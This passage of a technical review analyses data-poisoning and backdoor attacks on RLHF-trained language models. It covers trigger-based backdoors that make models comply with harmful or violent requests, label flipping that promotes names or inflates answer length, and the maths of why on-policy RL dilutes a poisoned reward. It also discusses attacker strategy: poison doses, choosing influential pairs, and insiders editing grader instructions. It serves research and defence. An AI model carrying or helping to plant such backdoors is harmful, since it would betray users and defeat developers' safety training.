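A reward model can pick a favourable mention only if the policy has written one. The chance that at least one of the sampled responses contains such a mention is 28% if the policy writes one once in 100 attempts, and 0.3% if it writes one once in 10,000.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the intended mention rose over the rounds and reached at least 10%. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Eleven of the twelve attacks aimed at favourable mentions succeeded, compared with seven of the twelve aimed at unfavourable ones. In ten of the favourable attacks, more than 93% of answers contained the intended mention after three rounds. The most successful attacks would be easy to notice in use, since the policy brought up the name in almost every answer, even where it was irrelevant.

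Two favourable attacks on the Reddit data show how much the outcome depended on SFT. The reward model for Coca-Cola scored poisoned responses above the originals in 94% of test pairs, and the one for the oil company Shell did so in 88%. Yet the Coca-Cola attack failed. Only 6% of final answers mentioned Coca-Cola favourably, compared with 93% for Shell. After SFT, before any selection by the reward model, the policy already praised Shell in 31% of its answers but Coca-Cola in only 3%.

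A low starting rate didn't always prevent success. On the Anthropic data, favourable mentions of refugees also began at 3% and ended at nearly 100%. But every attack with a rate above 5.3% after SFT succeeded. Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a name that the clean policy already mentions more often than that. They are extrapolating, because all 24 attacks also poisoned SFT.

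They also estimated what would happen if the attacker could poison only the SFT data. When an unpoisoned reward model chose among the poisoned policy's responses, it rarely picked one with the mention the attacker wanted unless most of the responses contained it. They therefore recommend that developers get SFT data and reward model data from different sources, or at least make sure the reward model data comes from a trustworthy source.

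Teaching the reward model a more specific goal took more varied poisoned data. When Baumgärtner and colleagues left out pairs contrasting the two sentiments, the reward model favoured almost any mention of the name, including hostile ones. Even with those pairs, it partly rewarded similar names. When the researchers replaced each name with a related one, such as a competitor's, the reward model still scored the altered response above the original in 64% of Anthropic pairs and 75% of Reddit pairs.

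### Making answers longer

Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, tested a weaker attacker, an annotator who can only change labels and can't write prompts or responses. The attacker's goal was to make answers longer, which costs users more when a company charges by the token. SFT used clean data from another source, so any effect on the policy had to come through the reward model.

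RankPoison is an attack that flips preference labels to make a model write longer answers. Among pairs in which the rejected response was longer, it flips those that should add most to length without damaging safety. It was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on a public dataset of 330,000 preference pairs about safety. With 5% of the labels flipped, the poisoned policy gave a longer answer than the clean policy on 73% of test prompts, and average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. The share of harmful answers also rose, from 7.4% to 9.9%.

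The reward model changed much less than in the attacks described above. An unpoisoned reward model scored the longer response higher in 42% of pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50%. The attack had only removed a mild preference for shorter answers, yet it made the policy's answers more than a third longer, perhaps because the policy didn't have to produce a new kind of answer. Its answers to a given prompt already vary in length, so PPO always has some longer ones to reinforce.

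However, the attack failed when only 1% of labels were flipped, as the poisoned policy gave the longer answer on fewer than half of the prompts. Wang and colleagues put the minimum for a successful attack at 3%, or about 9,900 labels if all 330,000 pairs were in the training set. The attack used no trigger to set the false labels apart, so the honest labels counteracted them.

Wang and colleagues also tried to tie longer answers to a trigger, which was a particular common word at the start of a question. The reward model learned the distinction well. The share of pairs in which it scored the longer response higher rose from 33% to 65% for questions with the trigger, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% for other questions.

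The policy distinguished less sharply than the reward model between questions with and without the trigger. It gave longer answers than the clean policy on 70% of questions with the trigger and 54% of the others. Average length rose by 24% with the trigger and 14% without it. Much of the change therefore occurred on questions where the reward model's treatment of length had hardly changed. Wang and colleagues say their attack is less effective because it targets only the reward model and doesn't interfere with reinforcement learning directly.

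### A kind of request as the trigger

A trigger can be a type of request rather than a fixed word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used violent intent combined with an angry tone as the trigger, aiming to make a model comply when an angry user asks for help with violence. Different users express anger in different words, so the model has to recognise phrasings that were absent from the poisoned data.

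They used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, and poisoned both the SFT and preference data. Most of their experiments used DPO, but they repeated the attack with a learned reward model and PPO on two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. With 1% of the data poisoned, the two models gave harmful answers to 57% and 66% of violent requests with new angry phrasing. With 10% poisoned, the rates were 69% and 75%.

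Dutta and colleagues also tested the fixed trigger word from Rando and Tramèr. With 1% of the data poisoned, the trigger made both models give harmful answers to 62% of violent requests. This appears to contradict the earlier 5% threshold, since 1% of this data is only about 425 pairs.

However, much of that 62% seems to have little to do with the trigger. The same models gave harmful answers to 42% and 44% of violent requests when angry text replaced the trigger word, although their poisoned data contained no such text. The trigger word therefore seems to add about 20 percentage points. The PPO results include no unpoisoned model, so it is unclear whether the remaining harmful answers come from the poison spreading beyond its trigger or from weak safety training to begin with.

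Dutta and colleagues tested each model on 200 prompts that should not activate the backdoor: 150 harmless requests and 50 violent ones without a trigger. The PPO models gave harmful answers to 22–25% of these prompts.

The poison was also confined to violent prompts. Dutta and colleagues found 8,578 of these in the dataset, so the 425 poisoned pairs amount to about 5% of them, compared with 1% overall. The test requests were all violent too, so the attack is closer to Rando and Tramèr's single-topic backdoor, which worked at 3%, than to their universal one.

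### What "far more poison" means

Some of these attacks appear to need less poisoned data than the universal backdoor because researchers report the amount as a percentage. The table gives the smallest amount at which each team reported an effect on the policy.

| Attack | Goal | Lowest successful dose | Who writes the responses | Poison also in SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, universal | Comply with any harmful request when the trigger appears | 5%, about 2,100 pairs | The developer's model | Yes |
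| Rando and Tramèr, one topic | Comply with requests on that topic when the trigger appears | 3%, about 1,280 pairs | The developer's model | Yes |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Mention a name in a chosen sentiment | 1%, 3,500 pairs; or 4.6%, 2,000 pairs | The attacker | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Write longer answers | 3%, about 9,900 pairs | The developer's model | No |
| Dutta and colleagues, with PPO | Comply with violent requests when the trigger appears | 1%, about 425 pairs | The developer's model | Yes |

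Promoting a name took about as many poisoned pairs as the universal backdoor, or more, and lengthening answers took several times as many. Smaller amounts of poison might also have worked, because Baumgärtner and colleagues tested only one amount per dataset on the policy, and Dutta and colleagues tested nothing below 1%. But in the published figures, only the attacks confined to one kind of request needed clearly fewer pairs than the universal backdoor.

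The goals still differ in how much the policy's behaviour has to change. Ordinary answers vary in length and sometimes mention well-known companies, so the policy already produces some of what the attacker wants to reward. But a policy that has learned to be harmless seldom complies with harmful requests, with or without a trigger. Putting poisoned responses into SFT can partly close this gap by teaching the policy to write what the reward model will later favour, as in the Shell attack. This can't fully explain why some attacks need less poisoned data, because Rando and Tramèr also put their poisoned responses into SFT and still needed to poison 5% of the data.

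The claim that reinforcement learning "needs far more poison" can therefore refer to two different comparisons. One is between the reward model and the policy in the same experiment. Rando and Tramèr badly damaged the reward model with 212 pairs but needed about 2,100, ten times as many, to change the policy. This comparison is sound for a universal backdoor planted through false labels, if one allows for the different standards of success. The reward model counts as broken when it does slightly worse than chance on triggered pairs, while the policy has to produce harmful text. If the standard for the reward model were an almost complete reversal, the attack would need about 1,700 pairs at the 7B size, and most of the gap would disappear.

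Wan and colleagues needed about 100 poisoned demonstrations to make a model judge a name favourably, roughly a twentieth of the 2,100 falsely labelled pairs. But that goal is much narrower than making a model comply with any harmful request, and Rando and Tramèr failed to achieve the broader goal by SFT alone, even with twice as many pairs. Their experiment supports the view that the effect of a small number of false labels seldom carries over from the reward model to the policy when the behaviour is broad and the policy rarely produces it. It does not establish that demonstrations would have achieved the same goal with less poisoned data.

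## Why on-policy reinforcement learning dilutes a poisoned reward

A poisoned reward works only through responses that the policy generates during training, whereas a demonstration changes the policy even if the policy would never have generated it. If the policy seldom generates what the attacker wants, the corrupted reward seldom applies and has little effect on the finished model.

### The policy gradient

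Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward of the policy's own responses. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, the policy's parameters $\theta$ should move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

The last factor is the direction that makes response $y$ more likely, and SFT follows the same direction for a demonstration. The baseline $b$ is often the average reward for the prompt, and $r-b$ is the response's advantage. A response with a positive advantage becomes more likely. The sum also weights each response by $\pi(y\mid x)$, the policy's own probability of writing it. SFT has no such weight, because it trains on whatever responses are in the demonstration file.

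No developer can sum over every possible response, so the algorithm estimates the sum from a few samples. It can reward only the responses that it samples. Suppose a poisoned reward model would give 100 points to any answer that recommends butter for a burn. If the policy never recommends butter during training, those points have no effect.

### A case with two responses

Suppose the policy has only two possible answers to the burn question. It recommends butter with probability $p=0.001$ and cool water otherwise, and the poisoned reward model scores butter one point higher. Let $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of butter. Reinforcement learning raises $z$ with an expected gradient of $p(1-p)$, or 0.000999. SFT on a demonstration recommending butter raises it with a gradient of $1-p$, or 0.999, which is a thousand times as large.

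The difference shrinks as butter becomes more likely. If training takes a great many tiny steps, of equal size for both methods, the times needed to go from a starting value $z_0$ to $p=0.5$ are

$$t_{\text{RL}}=e^{-z_0}-e^{z_0}-2z_0,\qquad t_{\text{SFT}}=1-z_0-e^{z_0}.$$

| Starting probability | Reinforcement learning | SFT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 | 981 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 7.9 | 128 |
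| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Starting from $p = 0.001$, reinforcement learning takes about 905 of its 1,013 units of time to reach 0.01. Its total time grows roughly in proportion to $1/p$, while the time for SFT grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$.

The ratio of 128 is only an illustration and doesn't predict how much more poison an attack on a real reward model needs. A real policy chooses among very many responses, and an update to one of them changes others. Developers also use different learning rates for the two methods. A learned reward model may give partial credit to answers that lean towards what the attacker wants, so the policy can learn the behaviour gradually, without first having to produce all of it by chance.

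The slow start also occurs when there are more than two possible responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero whenever the rewards for the policy's responses have a small standard deviation. In the butter example, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or about 0.03. For simple linear models, they showed that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as one over the square of the standard deviation, while the time SFT needs grows at most with the logarithm of that quantity. PPO has the same problem. The Adam optimizer doesn't solve it, because it rescales the update for the whole batch, and such a prompt still contributes a negligible share.

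Razin and colleagues also checked whether bad luck in sampling could explain the slow learning. They trained small classifiers with so few possible outputs that they could compute the exact gradient. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs where the rewarded label initially had very low probability, while SFT learned the same inputs quickly.

### Sampling and GRPO's normalization

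Real training has to rely on samples, which makes matters worse for the attacker. If GRPO draws eight answers to the burn question, the chance that at least one recommends butter is

$$1-0.999^{8}\approx 0.8\%.$$

In the other 99.2% of groups, all eight answers earn the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls such groups silent. They are also common in ordinary training. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% when each group has eight answers.

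When butter does turn up, GRPO gives it a great deal of weight. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $k$ successes among $G$ responses, each success gets an advantage of

$$\hat A_+=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

For a lone success among eight, the mean is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the advantage is $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65. (The figure is 2.47 with the sample standard deviation, which *SPPO* (2026) uses.) If the reward for butter were 100 instead of 1, the mean and the standard deviation would grow in proportion and the advantage would still be 2.65. No response in a group of eight can exceed that value, however far its score is above the others. GRPO also borrows clipping from PPO to stop the policy changing too much in one round, but clipping removes little of the advantage, as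 Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*. The obstacle is therefore that the response is rare, and a larger reward does not overcome it.

Normalization partly offsets this rarity, but small groups get little of the benefit. Bay and Yearick calculated the expected push for a policy with a single log-odds, as in the butter example. The push is proportional to $p(1-p)$ without division by the standard deviation, and to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with the division and very large groups. At $p=0.001$, the division makes the push 32 times as strong in very large groups, but only 2.6 times as strong in groups of eight, according to their exact formula. The time to reach even odds falls from 1,013 units without the division to 63 with it and unlimited samples, but only to about 390 with eight samples. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) likewise concludes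 that finite groups severely underestimate the advantage of correct responses to very hard prompts.

These figures assume a clean reward of 0 or 1. A learned reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so almost every group produces a gradient. When a group contains no butter, GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies the small differences among the ordinary answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing this division improved results with a noisy Bradley–Terry reward. Because of the magnified noise, most groups move the policy in directions unrelated to butter.

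### The KL penalty

The KL penalty limits how far a poisoned reward could take the policy even if training ran forever. The policy that maximizes the full objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With two responses, the final log-odds of butter therefore equal the starting log-odds plus $1/\beta$ times the reward gap. Raising butter's probability from 0.001 to 0.5 requires a gap of $\beta\ln 999$, or about $6.9\beta$.

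The required gap is often small. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) used $\beta=0.05$ when it included the penalty, so a gap of 0.35 points would be enough. Wang, Basu and colleagues used $\beta=0.001$, so 0.007 points would be enough. The penalty can stop a rare behaviour if $\beta$ is large or if the poisoned reward model scores that behaviour only slightly higher, but a gap of one point overcomes the penalty at either of these values of $\beta$.

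Rarity also affects the penalty much less than it affects sampling. If the policy recommended butter once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the necessary reward gap would only double, to $13.8\beta$, but the time to reach even odds in the two-response case would grow about a thousandfold.

### Evidence from research on forgetting

Since 2025, several teams have studied why reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. None of their experiments involved poisoning, but their answers are relevant to the same mechanism.

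In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO or SFT without a KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their older abilities. To find out why, they compared four methods on the science questions. Two trained on the policy's own answers and two on answers collected beforehand, and one of each kind also made wrong answers less likely. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting and moved the model less from its starting point. Penalizing wrong answers made little difference. They explain that on-policy training can only reweight outputs to which the model already gives a non-negligible probability.

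Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty changed little, except when they trained the Llama models to follow instructions. This fits the arithmetic above, in which sampling constrains the policy far more than a small penalty does.

Neither result shows that a poisoned reward will fail. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with right-or-wrong rewards, that training ends at whichever policy is closest to the starting one and always earns the reward. If only butter earns the reward, every such policy recommends butter every time. The theorem predicts which of several successful policies training will reach, but it offers no protection when only the attacker's behaviour succeeds. In that case, dilution slows training without changing the final behaviour.

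A more recent paper, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026), challenges the benefit of on-policy data itself. Its experiments used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token, and separately varied the source of the training text, the student's loss and the learning rate. Average scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times as high. The source of the text mattered much less. Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning usually change several things at once, so some of the benefit attributed to on-policy data may come from smaller updates.

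But distillation lacks the feature that dilutes a poisoned reward, because the teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, including those the student never wrote. Under the forward KL loss, the push on a token is the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher gives "butter" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, the push is 0.899, even when the student wrote "water". The reverse KL loss weights each token by the student's own probability, so the push on "butter" would be only about 0.009 if "butter" and "water" were the only two tokens. Piskorz and colleagues found that students trained with forward KL reached 71–73% accuracy on the target tasks in every configuration, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%, depending largely on the learning rate.

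The experiment therefore narrows the account without refuting it. Training on on-policy text dilutes a bad training signal only if the signal is also weighted by the policy's own probability of giving the response, as it is in ordinary reinforcement learning from a reward.

### Other possible causes

Rarity is probably only one reason Rando and Tramèr needed about ten times as many false labels to change the policy as to damage the reward model. Three other causes are plausible.

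A reward model trained with few false labels may rank the harmful response higher by only a small margin, which would weaken the poisoned signal. With two possible responses, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$ times the square of that margin, where $p$ is the probability that the policy gives the harmful response, so a small margin and a rare behaviour both reduce the variance. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when its rewards vary little, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Rando and Tramèr did not vary the margin while holding the PPO prompts fixed, so the margin's contribution to the dilution is still conjecture.

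There may also be too few triggered prompts. If PPO samples one response per prompt and the policy complies with a triggered request once in 100 attempts, 212 triggered prompts yield about two harmful responses in one pass, and 2,100 yield about 21. A second epoch of PPO at 3% poison produced a weak backdoor, which gives this explanation some support, but it also doubled the training on clean prompts, so the effect can't be attributed to the extra exposure to triggered prompts alone. Nobody knows how often the policy complied with triggered requests before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr judged their trained policies on responses built from the most likely token at each step, which can't reveal a behaviour that the policy shows once in 100 samples.

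The third candidate is interference from clean prompts. In their data, every clean prompt rewards the less harmful answer, and part of that lesson may carry over to prompts with the trigger. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the prompts has the trigger, that a share $s$ of each clean update carries over, and that the rewards on the two kinds of prompt are equal and opposite. While the harmful answer is equally likely with and without the trigger, the net push towards it on triggered prompts is proportional to

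$$f-(1-f)\,s.$$

The push is positive only if $s$ is below $f/(1-f)$, which is 5.3% when 5% of the prompts are poisoned and 0.5% when 0.5% are. If interference works like this, an attacker has to corrupt a minimum fraction of the data, no matter how long training lasts.

Nobody has tested this in Rando and Tramèr's setting. The nearest evidence comes from *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which planted a backdoor through verifiable rewards. About 200 poisoned items worked similarly well whatever the amount of clean data, which suggests that clean data doesn't interfere strongly. But the clean data was mathematics, science and programming tasks, which did not reward the model for refusing anything. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the clean mathematics problems alone left its rate of harmful answers to triggered requests almost unchanged (13.9% before, 15.6%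 after). Clean prompts that reward refusals could interfere much more.

An experimenter could separate the causes by choosing the triggered prompts in advance and assigning their rewards directly, without a learned reward model. Varying the reward margin, the number of triggered prompts and the kind of clean data one at a time would then show how much each contributes.

### When dilution should fail

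If rarity is the main obstacle, a poisoned reward should work well when the policy already shows the behaviour fairly often. The push $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p=0.5$, and starting from $p=0.1$, reinforcement learning takes only about four times as long as SFT. The attack on answer length fits this pattern. Confidence and flattery also vary from one answer to the next, so the same may hold for them.

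A behaviour that is rare in general may be common after a particular prompt, and the policy gradient depends on the probability given the prompt, $\pi(y\mid x)$. If the attacker's prompt raises the probability of a response from 0.001 to 0.1, the time to even odds in the two-response case falls from 1,013 units to 13. One reason Guo and colleagues needed so few prompts for their attack is that those prompts made harmful answers easier to sample. The behaviour learned this way is tied to the prompt at first and may or may not spread to other prompts.

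Earlier training can have the same effect. In the two-response case, SFT needs 4.8 units to raise $p$ from 0.001 to 0.1 and reinforcement learning needs another 13.3, for a total of about 18. Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern with unpoisoned tasks. On a dataset of questions about stories, a small language model reached an average reward of 0.10 with reinforcement learning alone and 0.54 when SFT came first. After SFT on 1% of the inputs for 40% of the usual steps, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. Raising the learning rate or sampling more randomly did not help.

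An attacker who can place a few demonstrations before a corrupted reward therefore gains much more than one would expect from so few examples. But this works only if the demonstrations make the behaviour more likely, and the mislabelled responses that Rando and Tramèr put into SFT may have been too mild to do so.

Dilution should also weaken when the corrupted reward applies to every prompt, because no clean prompts then train the policy against the behaviour and more responses can earn the corrupted reward. If the policy shows the behaviour once in 1,000 responses, a pass over 42,500 prompts with one sample each rewards it about 42 times, compared with about twice when only 5% of the prompts are affected. An annotator can hardly corrupt the reward on every prompt, but an insider who edits a grader's instructions can. Even then, the reward can reinforce only what the policy writes, so an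 insider who wanted a behaviour that never appears in the samples would still need a prompt or some earlier training to elicit it.

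## Poisoning preference data when no reward model is trained

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on stored responses, so a false label should work more like a poisoned demonstration than a poisoned reward. The mathematics supports this, but the experiments only partly support it.

### The loss and its gradient

DPO starts from the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, retrace the derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023. Solving for the reward gives

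$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ gives the loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

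This is the reward model's loss with the margin $m$ in place of the gap between two scores. The margin measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Training changes the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\big].$$

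The first term in the brackets is the direction SFT would follow if the chosen response were a demonstration. The second term makes the rejected response less likely. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so $m=0$ and every pair has a weight of $\sigma(0)=0.5$. The weight shrinks as the policy learns the label, and reaches 0.12 at $m=2$.

Unlike the policy gradient, this formula contains no factor of $\pi(y\mid x)$. Suppose again that the policy can give only two answers to the burn question, and that a false label marks butter as better than cool water. The initial push on the log-odds of butter is $0.5\beta$, however rare butter is. If butter's starting probability is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, reinforcement learning takes about 93 times as long to reach even odds. SFT takes 1.8 times as long and DPO with $\beta=0.1$ takes 2.3 times as long, so DPO is close to SFT by this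 measure.

### Random and selected pairs

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) tried Rando and Tramèr's universal backdoor with DPO. They used the same set of about 42,500 Anthropic pairs and trained LoRA adapters for three models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They poisoned random pairs in some runs and the pairs they estimated would influence training most in others. GPT-4 then rated the harmfulness of the responses from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for Llama 2.

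| Share of pairs poisoned | Poisoned pairs | Random, 2 epochs | Selected, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Selected, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | about 425 | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Training on 212 selected pairs had about the same effect as training on 1,700 random ones after five epochs, but hardly any effect after two. The result also depends on the model. When Mistral was trained for five epochs with 0.5% selected poison, an unpoisoned reward model scored its triggered responses 1.6 points below its untriggered ones. With 1%, the gap was 4.6 points.

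With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed 4–5% poison, about as much as PPO, as Pathmanathan and colleagues say in the body of their paper. Their abstract contrasts 0.5% for DPO with at least 4% for PPO, which makes DPO look about eight times as vulnerable, but that comparison changes both the algorithm and the choice of pairs, and the choice of pairs accounts for the lower figure.

It is unclear whether selection would help as much under PPO. Rando and Tramèr gained little by choosing the pairs with the largest difference in harm, but that criterion differs from estimated influence on a DPO policy. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning make it more robust to selected poison, but they did not run PPO to test this.

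The result for random pairs suggests that PPO's high threshold isn't due only to the policy seldom writing harmful responses. If it were, DPO, which doesn't sample responses, should have needed much less than the 5% poison PPO needed. Something that affects both methods probably limits the attack as well, such as mild poisoned responses or interference from clean pairs. The evidence is weak, however, because the PPO figure comes from another team's experiment with a different training set-up.

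Selecting influential pairs also requires more access than an ordinary annotator has. Pathmanathan and colleagues estimated influence with a model already trained on a clean copy of the whole dataset. The most influential 0.5% of pairs also differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of theirs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A person who publishes a preference dataset, or an insider who prepares one, is a more plausible attacker here than a contractor who labels a few hundred pairs.

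Without a trigger, the attack needed far more poisoned data. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels (about 10,600 pairs) had the same effect as flipping a random 50%. Labels no longer indicate which response is less harmful once half of them are flipped at random, so the 25% attack probably cancels the safety training without teaching the model to prefer harm.

The backdoor grew stronger with more epochs and with a smaller $\beta$. With a smaller $\beta$, the policy must move further from the reference model to reach a given margin, so the weight on each pair stays high for longer.

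Filtering by loss did not work for Pathmanathan and colleagues as it had for Wan and colleagues. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss caught few of the poisoned ones. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs chosen for their influence, but few of those chosen at random.

### Differences between models and methods

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested DPO on 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned only the preference pairs and left SFT clean, so any effect had to come through DPO. They pursued two goals, both tied to a trigger:

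- **Mentioning a name or topic.** The attacker rewrites the preferred response to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration. The poison made up 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, or about 4,800 of 160,800 pairs.
- **Lowering the quality of answers.** The attacker flips labels so that the response that is less helpful, truthful or honest, or that follows instructions less closely, counts as better. The poison made up 5% of a dataset called UltraFeedback, or 3,098 pairs.

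For the first goal, success was measured by how much the share of answers containing the mention rose compared with a clean model. Averaged over the four targets, this increase ranged from 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size did not explain the differences, since larger models were generally more vulnerable in the Qwen-2.5 series but less vulnerable in the Yi-1.5 series. Even when Yi-1.5-9B was trained for up to five epochs instead of one, its mentions of Tesla and Trump rose by less than 10 points.

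Results also varied widely within a single model. In Llama-3-8B, mentions of Trump rose by 86 points and mentions of Tesla by only 6. Fu and colleagues suggest that such differences may depend on how often a clean model already mentions the target. But when they changed only the trigger, the increase in Tesla mentions in the same model ranged from 5 to 97 points. The clean model mentioned Tesla equally rarely in every case, so rarity can't explain that range. DPO can make a rare response common, but whether it does depends heavily on how easily the model learns the trigger.

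For the second goal, the trigger lowered the helpfulness score from an open reward model by 21 to 58 points, and honesty by at most 12. Some of these backdoors also worked without the exact trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a date in the prompt, and the poisoned pairs covered two consecutive years. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years, 27 for the poisoned years, and 28 and 32 for the two years after them. Fu and colleagues call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to pursue other goals later. The experiment shows that the model generalized a rule about dates, but provides no evidence that it had a goal.

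To see how the effect grows, Fu and colleagues varied the poison from 0.01% to 5% of the data and fitted equations for how often the model mentioned a name. For Tesla mentions in Llama-3-8B, with $r$ as the poison fraction and $f$ as the frequency of mentions,

$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41 .$$

Each additional percentage point of poison therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation gives 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at 0.1% poison, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. This implies that small doses have almost no effect and that most of the increase comes at higher doses, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. The relationship cannot hold at every dose, because the equation fitted to Trump mentions in the same model gives a frequency of 189% at 3% poison.

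These runs kept the dataset size fixed, as did the early work on instruction tuning, so they don't show whether the number or the fraction of poisoned examples matters.

Fu and colleagues also compared DPO with four related methods that train on stored preference pairs. They used Llama-2-7B and tried to lower its helpfulness or harmlessness when the trigger was present.

| Method | Average drop with the trigger | Average change without the trigger |
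|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 points | 6.5 points |
| rDPO, designed for noisy labels | 28.6 points | 4.9 points |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 points | 4.6 points |
| SimPO | 27.6 points | 4.3 points |
| IPO, designed to reduce overfitting | 22.7 points | 11.6 points |

The paper describes rDPO as more vulnerable, but its average is slightly below DPO's. The first four methods are too close to rank. IPO resisted the backdoor best, but its behaviour without the trigger changed the most, so part of the poison's effect may have spread to ordinary prompts.

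### Ranking a response higher without writing it

A model can learn a poisoned preference almost perfectly and still seldom show it in its output. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned data that also raises a model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use it. With SFT, the backdoors worked on 82–100% of triggered test inputs in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. The researchers then tried DPO on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had both already been through clean SFT. They poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make the models express a negative view of AI whenever the topic came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion.

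| Model | Poisoned pairs ranked as the attacker wanted, before and after DPO | New prompts that drew a negative view, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Qwen learned the ranking slightly better than Pythia but wrote the negative view much less often. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because DPO trains a relative preference, whereas SFT directly raises the probability of the target response.

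Suppose the policy gives one stored answer recommending cool water a probability of $10^{-20}$ and one recommending butter $10^{-22}$. (Any particular answer of several dozen words is extremely improbable.) A false label marks the butter answer as better, and training lowers the probability of the cool water answer to $10^{-24}$ and that of the butter answer to $10^{-23}$. The butter answer now ranks higher, and with $\beta=0.1$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.41, but the policy is ten times less likely to write the butter answer than before. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may also recommend cool water.

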